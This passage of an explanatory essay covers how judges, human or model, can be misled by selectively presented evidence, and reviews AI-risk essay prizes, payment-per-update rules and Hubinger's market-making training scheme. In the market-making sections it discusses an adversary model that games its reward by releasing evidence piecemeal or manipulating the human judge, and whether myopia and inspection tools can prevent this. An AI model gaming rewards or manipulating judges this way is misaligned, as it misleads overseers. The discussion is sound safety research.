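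Now an advocate for the 60% coin shows the judge only the ten heads. If she treats them as the whole record, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each head, a factor of about 58 in total, and ends at about 98%. An advocate for the other coin could bring her down to about 2% by showing only the ten tails from the same 20 flips, and neither advocate would have to invent a flip.

This judge violates conservation of expected evidence, because anyone who knows which side the advocate is on can predict which way she will move. Even the 40% coin gives eight heads in 20 flips on average, enough to bring her to 0.96. The limits above don't hold for her either. An advocate can bring an ideal judge from a prior of 0.5 to 0.9 at most 56% of the time. This judge passes 0.9 after six heads, and 20 flips produce at least six heads about 94% of the time, averaged over the two coins.

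The remedy is to ask what the advocate would have shown if the facts had been different. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* puts the point in terms of what the judge actually learns. She doesn't learn only that a flip came up heads. She learns that a speaker with a particular way of choosing what to report reported a head. The same ten heads can justify very different conclusions:

| What the judge knows | Credence in the 60% coin |
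|---|---|
| There were 10 flips, and the advocate showed all of them | 98% |
| There were 20 flips, and the advocate showed every head | 50% |
| There were 20 flips, and the advocate shows ten heads whenever there are at least ten | 78% |
| There were 50 flips, and the advocate shows ten heads whenever there are at least ten | 50% |

In the 78% case, the advocate could show ten heads 87% of the time with the 60% coin but only 24% of the time with the 40% coin, so seeing ten heads is still some evidence for the 60% coin. With 50 flips, either coin almost always gives at least ten heads, so seeing ten is almost no evidence for either coin.

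A judge who knows the advocate's rule for choosing what to report can correct for it. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a later essay that builds on the same coin problem, stresses how badly a judge can be misled when wrong about the rule. If a coin that lands heads 99% of the time is flipped ten thousand times, a reporter has about 100 tails to show to anyone who believes the reporter is impartial. The essay therefore treats open cherry-picking as less harmful than hidden cherry-picking. With arguments about AI risk, the judge usually doesn't know how many considerations the advocate looked at and left out, so even a wary judge has to guess how much to correct.

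*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against overcorrecting by dismissing any unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it. A judge who already knows her own side's best arguments has no reason to assume that an opponent is hiding more of them. She still has to count the facts the opponent shows her as evidence. Selective evidence is most dangerous to someone hearing about a question for the first time, from one side only.

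In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested how well people correct for selection when an information source responds to their own starting belief. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Participants first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three on the guessed side. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a test on it.

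Suppose the numbers are 110, 130, 130, 150, 70 and 50. A participant sees 110, guesses "above", and is shown 130, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but all six average about 107. The participant can't know the two missing numbers but can work out that both are below 100. The possible numbers below 100 average 70, and using 70 for each missing number gives an estimate of 110.

Many participants averaged only the numbers on the screen, so their estimates leaned towards their first guess. Enke compared them with a control group who saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number, and so had the same information without having to infer it. Among participants with a stable pattern, 87% either corrected exactly for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. A short on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half, and making the arithmetic harder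 increased it. Many people apparently never thought about the missing numbers, which suggests that a written prompt to consider what the advocate left out could be an easy way to protect judges.

People do better when the selection is obvious, but still not well enough. In an experiment in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), a sender saw the true state and several noisy signals about it, but could show a receiver only one or three of those signals. The sender had either just as many signals as could be shown, or 10, or 50. Receivers wanted to guess the state correctly, while senders wanted the guess to be as high as possible.

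Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more signals to choose from, as they should, but their guesses were still too high in every version. They made errors of similar size whether the sender had withheld signals or picked the best ones, but picking was far more common, so it did more harm overall. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to disclose their full quota of signals does little good when they have many to pick from. A minority of senders did not exploit the receiver and consistently avoided showing high signals when the true state was low.

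Receivers in this experiment knew how many signals the sender had, but a funder judging an essay competition doesn't know how many pieces of evidence each entrant had. The experiment therefore probably underestimates the problem.

### When a second advocate helps

Courts deal with selected evidence by giving the other side a lawyer. This works perfectly in the coin example, where an opponent can show the ten tails to cancel the ten heads, so even a judge who has never thought about selection ends at 50%.

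Economic theory suggests that a shrewd enough judge might not need the opponent. Suppose a seller can prove a product's quality, rated from 1 to 10, or stay silent, but can't lie. A seller with a 10 will prove it. The judge then knows that a silent seller has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 also does better by proving it, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically and knows both which facts are relevant and what the interested parties want. If the judge lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition isn't enough in general. Sufficiently opposed interests help such a judge, because each party then wants to show any fact that hurts the other.

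Two advocates who both want the judge to believe in the 60% coin would mislead her as badly as one advocate would. An opponent who has found only five of the ten tails would leave her 88% confident in the 60% coin.

Limiting how much each advocate can show causes a different failure. Suppose the 20 flips gave 14 heads and 6 tails, which should bring the judge to 96%, but each advocate may show only five flips. One shows five heads and the other shows five tails, so the judge stays at 50%, just as she would if there had been 10 heads and 10 tails. Even a sophisticated judge would do no better, because both advocates can nearly always find five flips that suit them. Competition makes the presentation balanced without making the judge's belief accurate. A debate with short speeches runs the same risk if the judge can't tell that one side has many more good points it didn't have time to make.

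*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that adding advocates can increase or decrease the information a judge receives. It also identifies the condition under which competing advocates always reveal at least as much as they would if they coordinated. Roughly, each advocate must be able to supply alone any further information that the advocates could produce together. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's earlier *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), every advocate can choose any investigation, and more competition tends to bring out more information.

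The prosecutor example shows why this condition matters. Suppose a defence lawyer can order any further test. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge is about to convict 60 defendants, half of them innocent, so the defence gains by ordering a test that separates the innocent from the guilty. In general, while the judge is uncertain, more information can win the defence some acquittals if she is inclined to convict, or win the prosecutor some convictions if she is inclined to acquit, so testing will continue until she knows the truth. But if only the prosecutor can run tests, the defence lawyer has the same incentive and no way to act on it. An outside critic of an AI company may be in that position if only the company can test the model.

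Laboratory evidence broadly supports the theory. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that a single sender tended to use a noisy investigation, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict, and that receivers followed its recommendation. Two competing senders together revealed more. In the model of *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), advocates compete to have the judge choose their own proposal. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they reveal everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

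A judge may also benefit from competition while hearing from only one advocate. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) models a judge who looks at what several advocates offer to reveal and then deals with only one. If the advocates are even slightly unsure of one another's preferences, the judge gets the full benefit of the information. This result is about what advocates commit to reveal, so it is little help to a judge who has to choose between finished arguments.

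### Priors that will not move

The same evidence moves a judge's credence less when that credence is near 0 or 1, so a weak argument can outscore a strong one. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises an ideal judge's credence from 0.001 to only about 0.02, a raw difference of 0.019. An argument with a ratio of 1.2 would score 0.045 with a judge who starts at 0.5. No argument can move a judge whose prior is exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying odds of zero by any ratio still gives zero.

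A judge whose credence is near 0 or 1 may be right not to move much, but the score can't distinguish well-founded certainty from dogmatism. Either way, advocates who can choose their audience or the claim they argue for have a reason to avoid such judges.

A published prior is even more useful to an advocate if the judge also publishes the reasoning behind it. For example, a judge might give a probability of 0.8 that advanced AI systems will pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and 0.25 that people will fail to stop them if they do, which makes the probability of the whole scenario 0.20. An advocate who wants to raise that to 0.5 should focus on the second claim, because even complete certainty about the first would raise the total only to 0.25. If the first probability stays at 0.8, the second has to rise to about 0.63.

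The advocate will therefore write about the second claim and praise the judge's view of the first. If 0.8 is too high, the advocate has no reason to say so, because correcting it would lower the total. The judge might read a hundred careful essays and never learn of an error in a premise that every advocate had a reason to accept.

### How priors affect the way people rate arguments

An advocate also benefits from using premises the judge already accepts, because people examine them less. In two experiments reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker. An advocate who knows the judge's beliefs can put the weakest step of an argument where the judge is least likely to check it.

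*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments by the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. Participants said how true they found political claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the U.S." and rated arguments for them. Good arguments gave relevant statistics or causal evidence, while bad ones used flawed reasoning, such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their agreement with the conclusion affected the ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument. Asking for the ratings before the beliefs made no apparent difference.

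In the third experiment, some arguments contained evidence both for and against their own conclusion. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order but reached opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their own politics. Differences in evidence can't explain this preference, because both versions presented almost the same evidence.

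In a follow-up study, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) asked 112 Americans to rate arguments from 1 to 6. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher than internally inconsistent ones, while going from complete disbelief in the conclusion to complete belief added about 1.2 points. The researchers found no sign that belief made people less sensitive to quality, since believers and disbelievers preferred the better arguments by a similar margin. Believers simply rated both kinds higher.

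The comparison of sizes deserves some caution because it sets the two extremes of opinion against a particular pair of good and bad arguments, and a worse set of bad arguments would have made quality look more important. Deans-Browne and colleagues also note that an effect of prior belief needn't be irrational. Someone who reads a neat proof that 1 equals 2 should suspect a hidden mistake, and a judge with good grounds for a belief can reasonably suspect one in an argument against it. That defence is weaker here because the researchers asked participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, not whether the conclusion was true.

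These studies measured ratings, and a judge can dislike an argument but still shift toward its conclusion. However, prizes and essay contests often use ratings to decide which entries get a closer reading. An advocate arguing for what the judge already believes would start with an advantage unrelated to the quality of the argument.

### Whether a model judge's changes are predictable

Conservation of expected evidence lets researchers test a judge without knowing any correct answers, by checking whether the judge's prior predicts how its belief then changes. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied a related test to how language models learn from examples in a prompt and found evidence against the idea that this learning is Bayesian. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the idea to a model that answers repeatedly while seeing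 its own earlier answers. Seeing those answers shouldn't systematically shift the model's belief.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned the test into a single number in *Martingale Score*. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current one.) They recorded a model's credence before and after a step of reasoning, then fitted a straight line that uses the starting credence to predict the change. The score is the line's slope, which is zero for an ideal judge. With a slope of 0.1, the average change from a starting credence of 0.8 is 0.05 higher than the average change from 0.3. They call a positive slope *belief entrenchment*, since the model tends to move further towards whichever side it already favours.

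They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about whether to accept conference papers. When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions, where no one can detect the problem by checking an answer key. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average.

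When two copies of a model debated each other, the results varied by topic. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 slopes were slightly negative, and none differed reliably from zero. For paper decisions, all 18 slopes were positive, 11 of them reliably so. Debate therefore didn't remove the tendency in general, at least when both debaters were the same model.

On forecasting questions, setups with scores further from zero also made less accurate predictions, which suggests that the score measures something that matters. He and his colleagues couldn't show the same link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance is a noisy measure of merit. They used GPT-4o to estimate the models' credences from their reasoning, and its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human evaluators. Random errors in estimating the prior are unlikely to explain the positive slopes, because they would tend to make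 the slope negative, for the same reason that extreme first answers drift back towards the middle. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the score to AI agents, uses each agent's previous belief to correct for such errors.

These experiments studied models reasoning without an advocate, but they suggest that if a model judge tends to strengthen its first impression, an advocate may gain by shaping that impression before the judge has reasoned about the rest of the evidence. Whether this works on the models of late 2026 is an open question.

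The slope can also miss the kind of exploitation in the coin example. If a judge's probability rises by 0.05 after every one-sided presentation, whatever the prior, the slope is zero because the prior doesn't help predict the change, but anyone could still predict the rise. Researchers who want to know whether one-sided advocates can exploit a model judge should therefore report its average change as well as the slope.

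## Prizes and payment rules that reward moving a judge

A funder who pays for changes of mind has to decide how large a change earns money, and whether payment should depend on what turns out to be true. The Future Fund required large changes and did not tie payment to what turned out to be true. When Beckstead announced its AI Worldview Prize on 23 September 2022, he stated a credence for each of three claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the levels an entrant would have to move it to.

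| Claim | Stated credence | Wins $500,000 | Wins $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The credences were Beckstead's own, not the fund's official position. He set the thresholds far from his credences because large changes would have clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise. The fund could also reward intermediate changes at its discretion.

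Some awards did not require changing the fund's mind. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three questions, and the same for a standard critique of its current position. It also promised $50,000 each for the three analyses that most informed its views and $15,000 each for at least three more. Someone who agreed with the fund could therefore win money, but less than half the smallest threshold prize.

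Beckstead recognised that entrants could reasonably doubt whether the judges, who ran the fund and had spent tens of millions of dollars in this area, would admit to a mistake. As a check, the forecasting company Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to independently read some of the most popular or nominated entries. For up to one entrant per question, the fund would pay at least $200,000 if the panel thought it had wrongly denied that person a threshold prize. Beckstead noted that superforecasters had proved their skill only on short-term events, and described them as "a lay jury of smart, calibrated, impartial people".

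FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the competition closed, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that entrants were very unlikely to receive any money. The competition therefore never showed whether a large prize could change the fund's mind.

### How often an ideal judge would pay

As the previous section showed, an ideal judge's credence can rise from *m* to *t* with probability at most *m*/*t*, and fall from *m* to *t* with probability at most (1 − *m*)/(1 − *t*). The figures below assume that the fund updates by Bayes' rule, that its stated credences are calibrated, and that an advocate can design the evidence freely. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, for or against the claim, that each move requires.

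| Claim | Move | Highest possible probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 15% to 35% | 43% | 3.1 |
| Catastrophe | 15% to 7% | 91% | 2.3 |
| Catastrophe | 15% to 75% | 20% | 17 |
| Catastrophe | 15% to 3% | 88% | 5.7 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% to 45% | 44% | 3.3 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% to 10% | 89% | 2.3 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% to 75% | 27% | 12 |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% to 3% | 82% | 8.1 |
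| AGI by 2100 | 60% to 30% | 57% | 3.5 |

Each limit applies to the whole competition, however many essays arrive. The fund could stop reading if its credence in catastrophe reached 35%, but its credence on stopping would still have to average 15%. The table also shows that equal prizes required different strengths of evidence. To win $1.5 million, an entrant needed evidence three times as strong to raise the fund's credence in catastrophe as to lower it.

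Under these limits, an advocate free to design the evidence could still have won a prize every time, by leaving the fund at 7% five times in seven and at 35% twice in seven, which averages 15%. The real obstacle was that entrants had to work with existing facts, many of which the fund had already considered.

### What entrants objected to

Beckstead asked readers what might stop the competition from changing the fund's mind. Many of their answers are in the comments on *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022).

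Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had started writing a case for higher risk but felt stuck because he didn't know the fund's cruxes, the points on which its view depended. Beckstead replied that he broadly agreed with a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the argument for catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability. He would probably change his view if someone convinced him that those probabilities should be much higher or lower. Entrants then had specific probabilities to argue against, but Beckstead didn't say which premises he was least sure about.

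Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that outside experts had already reviewed some of the reports Beckstead relied on, and that several had criticised them strongly. Entrants needed to know why those reviews had not changed the fund's mind, or they might reasonably conclude that nothing would. Tom Davidson, who wrote two of the reports, answered that he had responded to every review and that the reviews were more favourable than the quoted passages suggested. Yonatan Cale worried that if entrants attacked arguments the fund didn't hold, the fund might take the unclaimed prize as strong evidence that it was right.

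Guy Raveh thought it odd to offer so much money for changing one person's views instead of for arguments that would persuade many people. The fund's stated aim was to improve its own decisions. That is a reasonable justification for paying for advice, but it gives outsiders little reason to treat a winning essay as correct.

An entry might also have to win over other readers before the judge saw it. The fund did not promise to read every entry, and expected a winning argument to first attract praise or a recommendation from people it trusted. One commenter said about half the winners of a recent essay competition run by Open Philanthropy, another large funder of work on AI risk, had received almost no attention from readers. Without a commitment to read every entry, that competition's judges could easily have missed them.

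A commenter named Pablo suggested that the fund also reward work that confirmed its view, because such work could still change its decisions. For example, a funder that becomes surer its credence will stay near 15% might spend more now instead of saving until it learns more. Beckstead replied that a prize for this would have made the rules harder to explain, and that the best way to test a view was to see the strongest arguments against it. The reply is sensible, but entrants still had an incentive to disagree with the fund. Jay Bailey, who was thinking about entering, warned that the money could bias his research, so he planned to form his view before looking at the fund's.

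Several readers thought the questions were too narrow. The announcement said the fund might be focusing on entirely the wrong aspects of AI, but Michael Dickens pointed out that someone who proved this could not win a threshold prize. He noted that lowering the estimated probability of catastrophe from 15% to 1.5% would make work on AI risk a tenth as cost-effective, but so would showing that the problem costs ten times as much to solve, which might be much easier. Beckstead answered that the competition was an experiment, and that the fund had started with something it could explain and judge relatively cleanly.

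Entrants could still game precise questions. A commenter called TruePath observed that if AGI arrived before a nuclear war, AGI would probably play some part in the events leading up to the war, even if the war would have happened anyway. TruePath promised to use such technically valid arguments unless the fund clarified what it meant by catastrophe due to AGI. Such an essay could raise the stated probability without showing that AI was more dangerous.

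### Thresholds or payment per bit

The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected to the thresholds. If two essays together moved the fund's probability to 35%, the fund might award a prize to only the second, or to neither. If one essay raised the probability and another lowered it by the same amount, both would earn nothing. An entrant with evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out the evidence on one side. Most people would also prefer a tenth of a prize for certain to a one-in-ten chance of the whole prize. The rules did let the fund share a prize among entries that crossed a threshold together, but only at its discretion.

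Sempere suggested paying a fixed amount per bit of change. He didn't define the measure, but a natural choice is to count one bit each time the odds double or halve. Moving from 15% to 35% is then a change of 1.61 bits. The table compares this rule with a strict threshold and payment for the square of the change in probability. All three pay $500,000 for the full move.

| What the essays do | Strict threshold | Per bit | Squared change |
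|---|---|---|---|
| One essay moves the fund from 15% to 35% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| One moves it from 15% to 25%, another from 25% to 35% | $0 and $500,000 | $285,000 and $215,000 | $125,000 each |
| One moves it from 15% to 25%, another back to 15% | $0 each | $285,000 each | $125,000 each |

Payment per bit is much fairer to the two cooperating essays. If their evidence is independent, their order doesn't affect what each one earns, because each multiplies the odds by a fixed ratio.

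Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small updates are worth disproportionately little to decision-makers. Suppose a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive early or late, so it splits its budget evenly between projects suited to each case. If its credence in an early arrival rises to 51%, it moves 1% of its budget to the early-arrival projects, and each dollar moved does about 1% more good. If its credence rises to 60%, it moves 10%, and each dollar moved does about 10% more good. The second update is ten times as large but about a hundred times as valuable. Lukas Finnveden noted that the exact figures depend on how quickly extra spending becomes less useful, but agreed that the value grows roughly with the square of the change.

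The squared rule in the table follows this reasoning. It also matches the result in the first section that a calibrated judge's expected gain in accuracy equals the expected square of the belief change. But two essays that each move the fund's belief halfway together earn only half as much as one essay that moves it the whole way, so authors have a reason to hold back partial results until they can combine them. Cotton-Barratt suggested setting the total prize money by the size of the overall update and dividing it among the contributors. Sempere accepted that large shifts might be much more valuable, but distinguished what a funder values from what it should reward. He thought paying for information was less likely to have strange side effects than paying for changed minds.

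Payment per bit has its own serious side effect if the funder pays for every change, because someone can earn money by moving the judge back and forth. Suppose the coin from the previous section is flipped 20 times and gives 10 heads and 10 tails. Someone who shows the judge all 20 flips at once leaves her at 50% and earns nothing. If they instead show her one flip at a time, alternating heads and tails, each flip moves her by 0.58 bits. The total is 11.7 bits, worth about $3.6 million at the rate in the table, even though she still ends at 50%.

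This problem is older than the Future Fund's prize. Hubinger (2020) recounts in *AI safety via market making* that Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar" proposed paying a possible liar whenever the liar's information changed the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme would not work, because the liar could collect more by splitting the information into tiny pieces.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

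Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted the idea on a smaller scale. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2022) said work published after 23 September 2022 would be eligible, so people who had written for the Future Fund could resubmit that work.

Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes: two of $50,000, two of $37,500 and two of $25,000. Entrants had to address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The rules set no thresholds, and an essay could succeed by changing a judge's central estimate or the shape of their probability distribution, or by clarifying a concept or crux without changing any probability. Judges gave 67% of the weight to considerations that changed their beliefs and 33% to clarifying the underlying concepts.

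The judges were an anonymous panel of employees, so that entrants could not tailor their essays too closely to one person's beliefs. Open Philanthropy published the range of the panelists' credences, which was about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and 5% to 50% for catastrophe. The endpoints of the first range match the Future Fund's two $500,000 thresholds for that question. Because the panelists' credences varied so much, a good case for 25% would raise some and lower others, and the average might hardly move even if the essay had influenced everyone.

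The contest ranked entries against one another, so six people or teams would win even if no essay moved the judges far. That appears to be close to what happened. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reported 135 submissions. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two first prizes for arguing from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution gives no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to align them.

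David Wheaton won a second prize for arguing that AI systems are less than 1% likely by default to feign good aims to gain power later. Zach Freitas-Groff won the other second prize for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events. The third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe from existential risk, and Alex Bates, who analysed uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk. Open Philanthropy considered the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk the best recent challenge to its views, and gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize for it.

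A reader asked how far the winning essays had changed those views. Schukraft replied that he wouldn't say the entries had moved even the judges' opinions "a ton". The contest was looking for the best challenges, so it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than Open Philanthropy. He had also written that the judges sometimes liked a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. In practice, then, the contest rewarded useful opposing arguments as well as those that changed a judge's mind.

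The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already written a rebuttal to the essay on interest rates, and after the results he said he regretted not entering it. A successful rebuttal might have returned the judges to the views they held before reading the essay. Anyone comparing the judges' credences before and after the contest would then have given neither piece credit, even if the rebuttal had corrected a real mistake in the essay.

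### Paying for movement towards the truth

When somebody will eventually learn the answer, the sponsor can pay for moving a probability in the right direction. The economist Robin Hanson devised the logarithmic market scoring rule for this purpose. A market displays a probability, and anyone can change it. When the answer becomes known, each person who changed the probability receives, or pays if negative,

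*b* × ln(new probability of what happened / old probability of what happened),

where *b* is a scale in dollars that the sponsor chooses. With *b* = 1, someone who raises the probability of an event from 15% to 35% receives:

- **If the event happens:** ln(0.35 / 0.15) = 0.85.
- **If it does not:** ln(0.65 / 0.85) = −0.27.

Someone who believes 35% expects to gain 0.35 × 0.85 − 0.65 × 0.27, or about 0.12. Stopping at 30% or continuing to 40% would slightly reduce the expected gain. The rule is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that people maximise their expected payment by reporting their true credence. Someone who still believes 15% but moves the number to 35% expects to lose about 0.10. If the sponsor scaled the rule to pay $500,000 for a correct move, an entrant would lose about $158,000 for an incorrect one, whereas the Future Fund's entrants risked only their time.

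This rule also removes the gain from showing coin flips one at a time. A move from 15% to 25% and then from 25% to 35% pays the same total as a move from 15% to 35%. If the probability rises and then returns to 15%, the payments sum to zero whatever happens. The sponsor's total loss is also capped, because no probability can exceed 100%.

But the rule can't score anyone until the question is answered, and the Future Fund couldn't wait for an answer to its main question. Bets on extinction would also be lopsided, because nobody would be left to pay or collect if it happened. If humanity survived, someone who had raised the probability of extinction from 15% to 35% would lose 0.27, while someone who had lowered it from 15% to 7% would gain 0.09. Everyone would therefore profit from pushing the probability towards zero, including people who thought extinction likely.

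Some newer designs try to settle a market without waiting for the event. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the market has a fixed chance of ending after each report and pays earlier participants according to how well they predicted the last report. The paper's own design asks traders to submit evidence as well as beliefs. Once enough pieces of evidence have arrived, the market picks the winning answer at random, giving a higher chance to answers supported by a larger share of the evidence.

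Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain only a small amount by misreporting beliefs or withholding evidence. Their model assumes that each piece of evidence clearly supports or refutes an answer and that traders don't fabricate any. The researchers propose using a language model to check submissions and letting traders put up money to dispute its decisions. Their main example, choosing the better of two language models for a task, suits these assumptions because each piece of evidence can be a test question. Arguments about catastrophe rarely divide into countable units, and a judge would still have to decide which ones were valid.

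### AI safety via market making

Hubinger replaced the unknown answer with something observable sooner, namely what a human judge will believe after hearing the arguments. His proposal for training AI systems uses two models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will answer "yes" at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument meant to change this estimate as much as possible.
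3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate. The adversary's reward is the size of the change.
4. The two models repeat this until the estimate stops moving. The human considers all the arguments and gives a final probability.
5. Training brings the predictor's estimates closer to that final probability. After training, the developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

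Suppose the question is whether a program contains a security flaw. The predictor's initial estimate is 0.30. The adversary points to a suspicious function, and the estimate rises to 0.70, which earns a reward of 0.40. The adversary then shows that the program never uses the function. The estimate falls to 0.20, which earns another 0.50, and no further argument changes it. As training continues, the predictor learns to anticipate both arguments and starts at 0.20. Mentioning the suspicious function now earns the adversary nothing, because the predictor's estimate already accounts for the reply.

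The name comes from an analogy with a financial market. If traders can profit from any argument that will move a price, a stable price should already reflect all such arguments. Likewise, the predictor's stable estimate should match what the human would believe after hearing everything relevant. Hubinger expected his method to account for every potentially convincing position, whereas in debate, the rival protocol, the human hears only the cases for two answers.

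The adversary is rewarded for every change, so it could exploit the rule by releasing information in small pieces. Hubinger proposed making it myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for the reward at the current step and so has no incentive to save evidence for later. He saw this requirement as mostly an advantage, because he thought it would be easier to check that a model doesn't plan across steps at all than to check how far ahead it plans. To discourage lies, he also suggested letting the adversary question earlier copies of itself and expose their false statements.

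### Stable beliefs and true beliefs

A human can stop changing their mind while still being wrong. One reader imagined an opening argument that manipulates the human into a false belief and persuades them to ignore everything that follows, which would make their estimate stable. Another gave the simpler example of telling the human to run out of the room. Hubinger accepted that false arguments might convince people more than true ones, even after they had heard every counterargument, but he hoped that questioning the adversary would help.

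People may also take far longer to settle a question than training allows. A reader asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had asked such a system whether liberal democracy was a good idea, since people still haven't settled it. Hubinger said that he would train until the estimates converged, but that nobody could know how the predictor would handle questions that took longer to settle than any in its training.

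Another objection was that the estimates might never settle on the truth. Suppose 1,000 coins lie on a table and 600 show heads. The predictor and the adversary can see every coin, but the human sees only those the adversary reveals, one per step. The human counts the visible heads and adds half the number of hidden coins, so the first answer is 500. Each revealed coin then moves the answer by half, up for heads and down for tails. An adversary that reveals coins at random earns about half a point per step, because the predictor can't tell which coin will come next. After 20 steps it has earned about 10 points, while the human's answer has moved on average only from 500 to 502. With enough coins, this can continue for as long as the exchange lasts. If the predictor gave the true answer from the start and nothing moved it, the adversary would earn nothing.

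Hubinger replied that the adversary in this example isn't myopic in the sense he meant. It benefits from revealing coins at random because this shapes what the predictor learns to expect. A properly myopic adversary would take the predictor as given and ignore that effect. The critic asked how anyone would train such an adversary. Hubinger answered that ordinary training methods could avoid encouraging the wrong strategy, but that ruling it out would require tools for inspecting the model's reasoning, and it was unclear whether these would work.

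He had another answer to a related problem, where the human has to add a long list of numbers but can only check the sum of two at a time. The adversary can show the human the predictor's total for each half of the list, so the human has only one addition to check. The predictor learns to add short lists correctly first, then longer ones. The same method would work for counting coins.

But this requires the human to trust the predictor's answers to smaller questions, and not every question divides into smaller ones. The critic pointed out that the predictor could support the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 with the false claim that 2 + 5 = 8, then support the second with the first. A human can easily spot this circular reasoning in arithmetic, but might miss it in a long argument about AI risk. The critic thought some other argument might usually break such circles in practice, and said experiments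 would be the way to find out.

### Later versions

In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran a simplified version with existing language models. One copy of a model gave a probability that a claim was true, and another copy argued for whatever would change that probability most. The exchange ended after ten estimates, or when the last three fell within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared the first copy's final answers with its initial ones on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

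The results varied greatly between models. The Qwen models' accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. On questions about common misconceptions, the GPT models gained an average of 2.7 points and the Llama models 5.0, but both became slightly less accurate on questions about justice. One of the larger models, gpt-oss-120b, lost accuracy on four of the five question sets.

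This is limited evidence for Hubinger's proposal. No human judge took part, and the researchers prompted the models rather than training them for the two roles. Some of the gain may have come from giving a model another chance to answer. The stopping rule was loose. Estimates of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 would count as stable even though the answer had switched from "no" to "yes". Gho and colleagues assumed both copies acted in good faith and did not test deceptive arguments, which are the main concern when the adversary earns its reward by changing a belief.

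*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extended the idea beyond yes-or-no questions and addressed the problem of missing context. In its example, a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. A seller knows one fact that would raise her estimate to 40% and a second that would bring it back down to 20%. If the buyer pays for the immediate improvement in her forecast, as she estimates it after hearing the seller, the seller earns more by leaving out the second fact. With a logarithmic score, she would estimate the improvement at 0.31 after hearing the first fact alone, but at 0.04 after hearing both.

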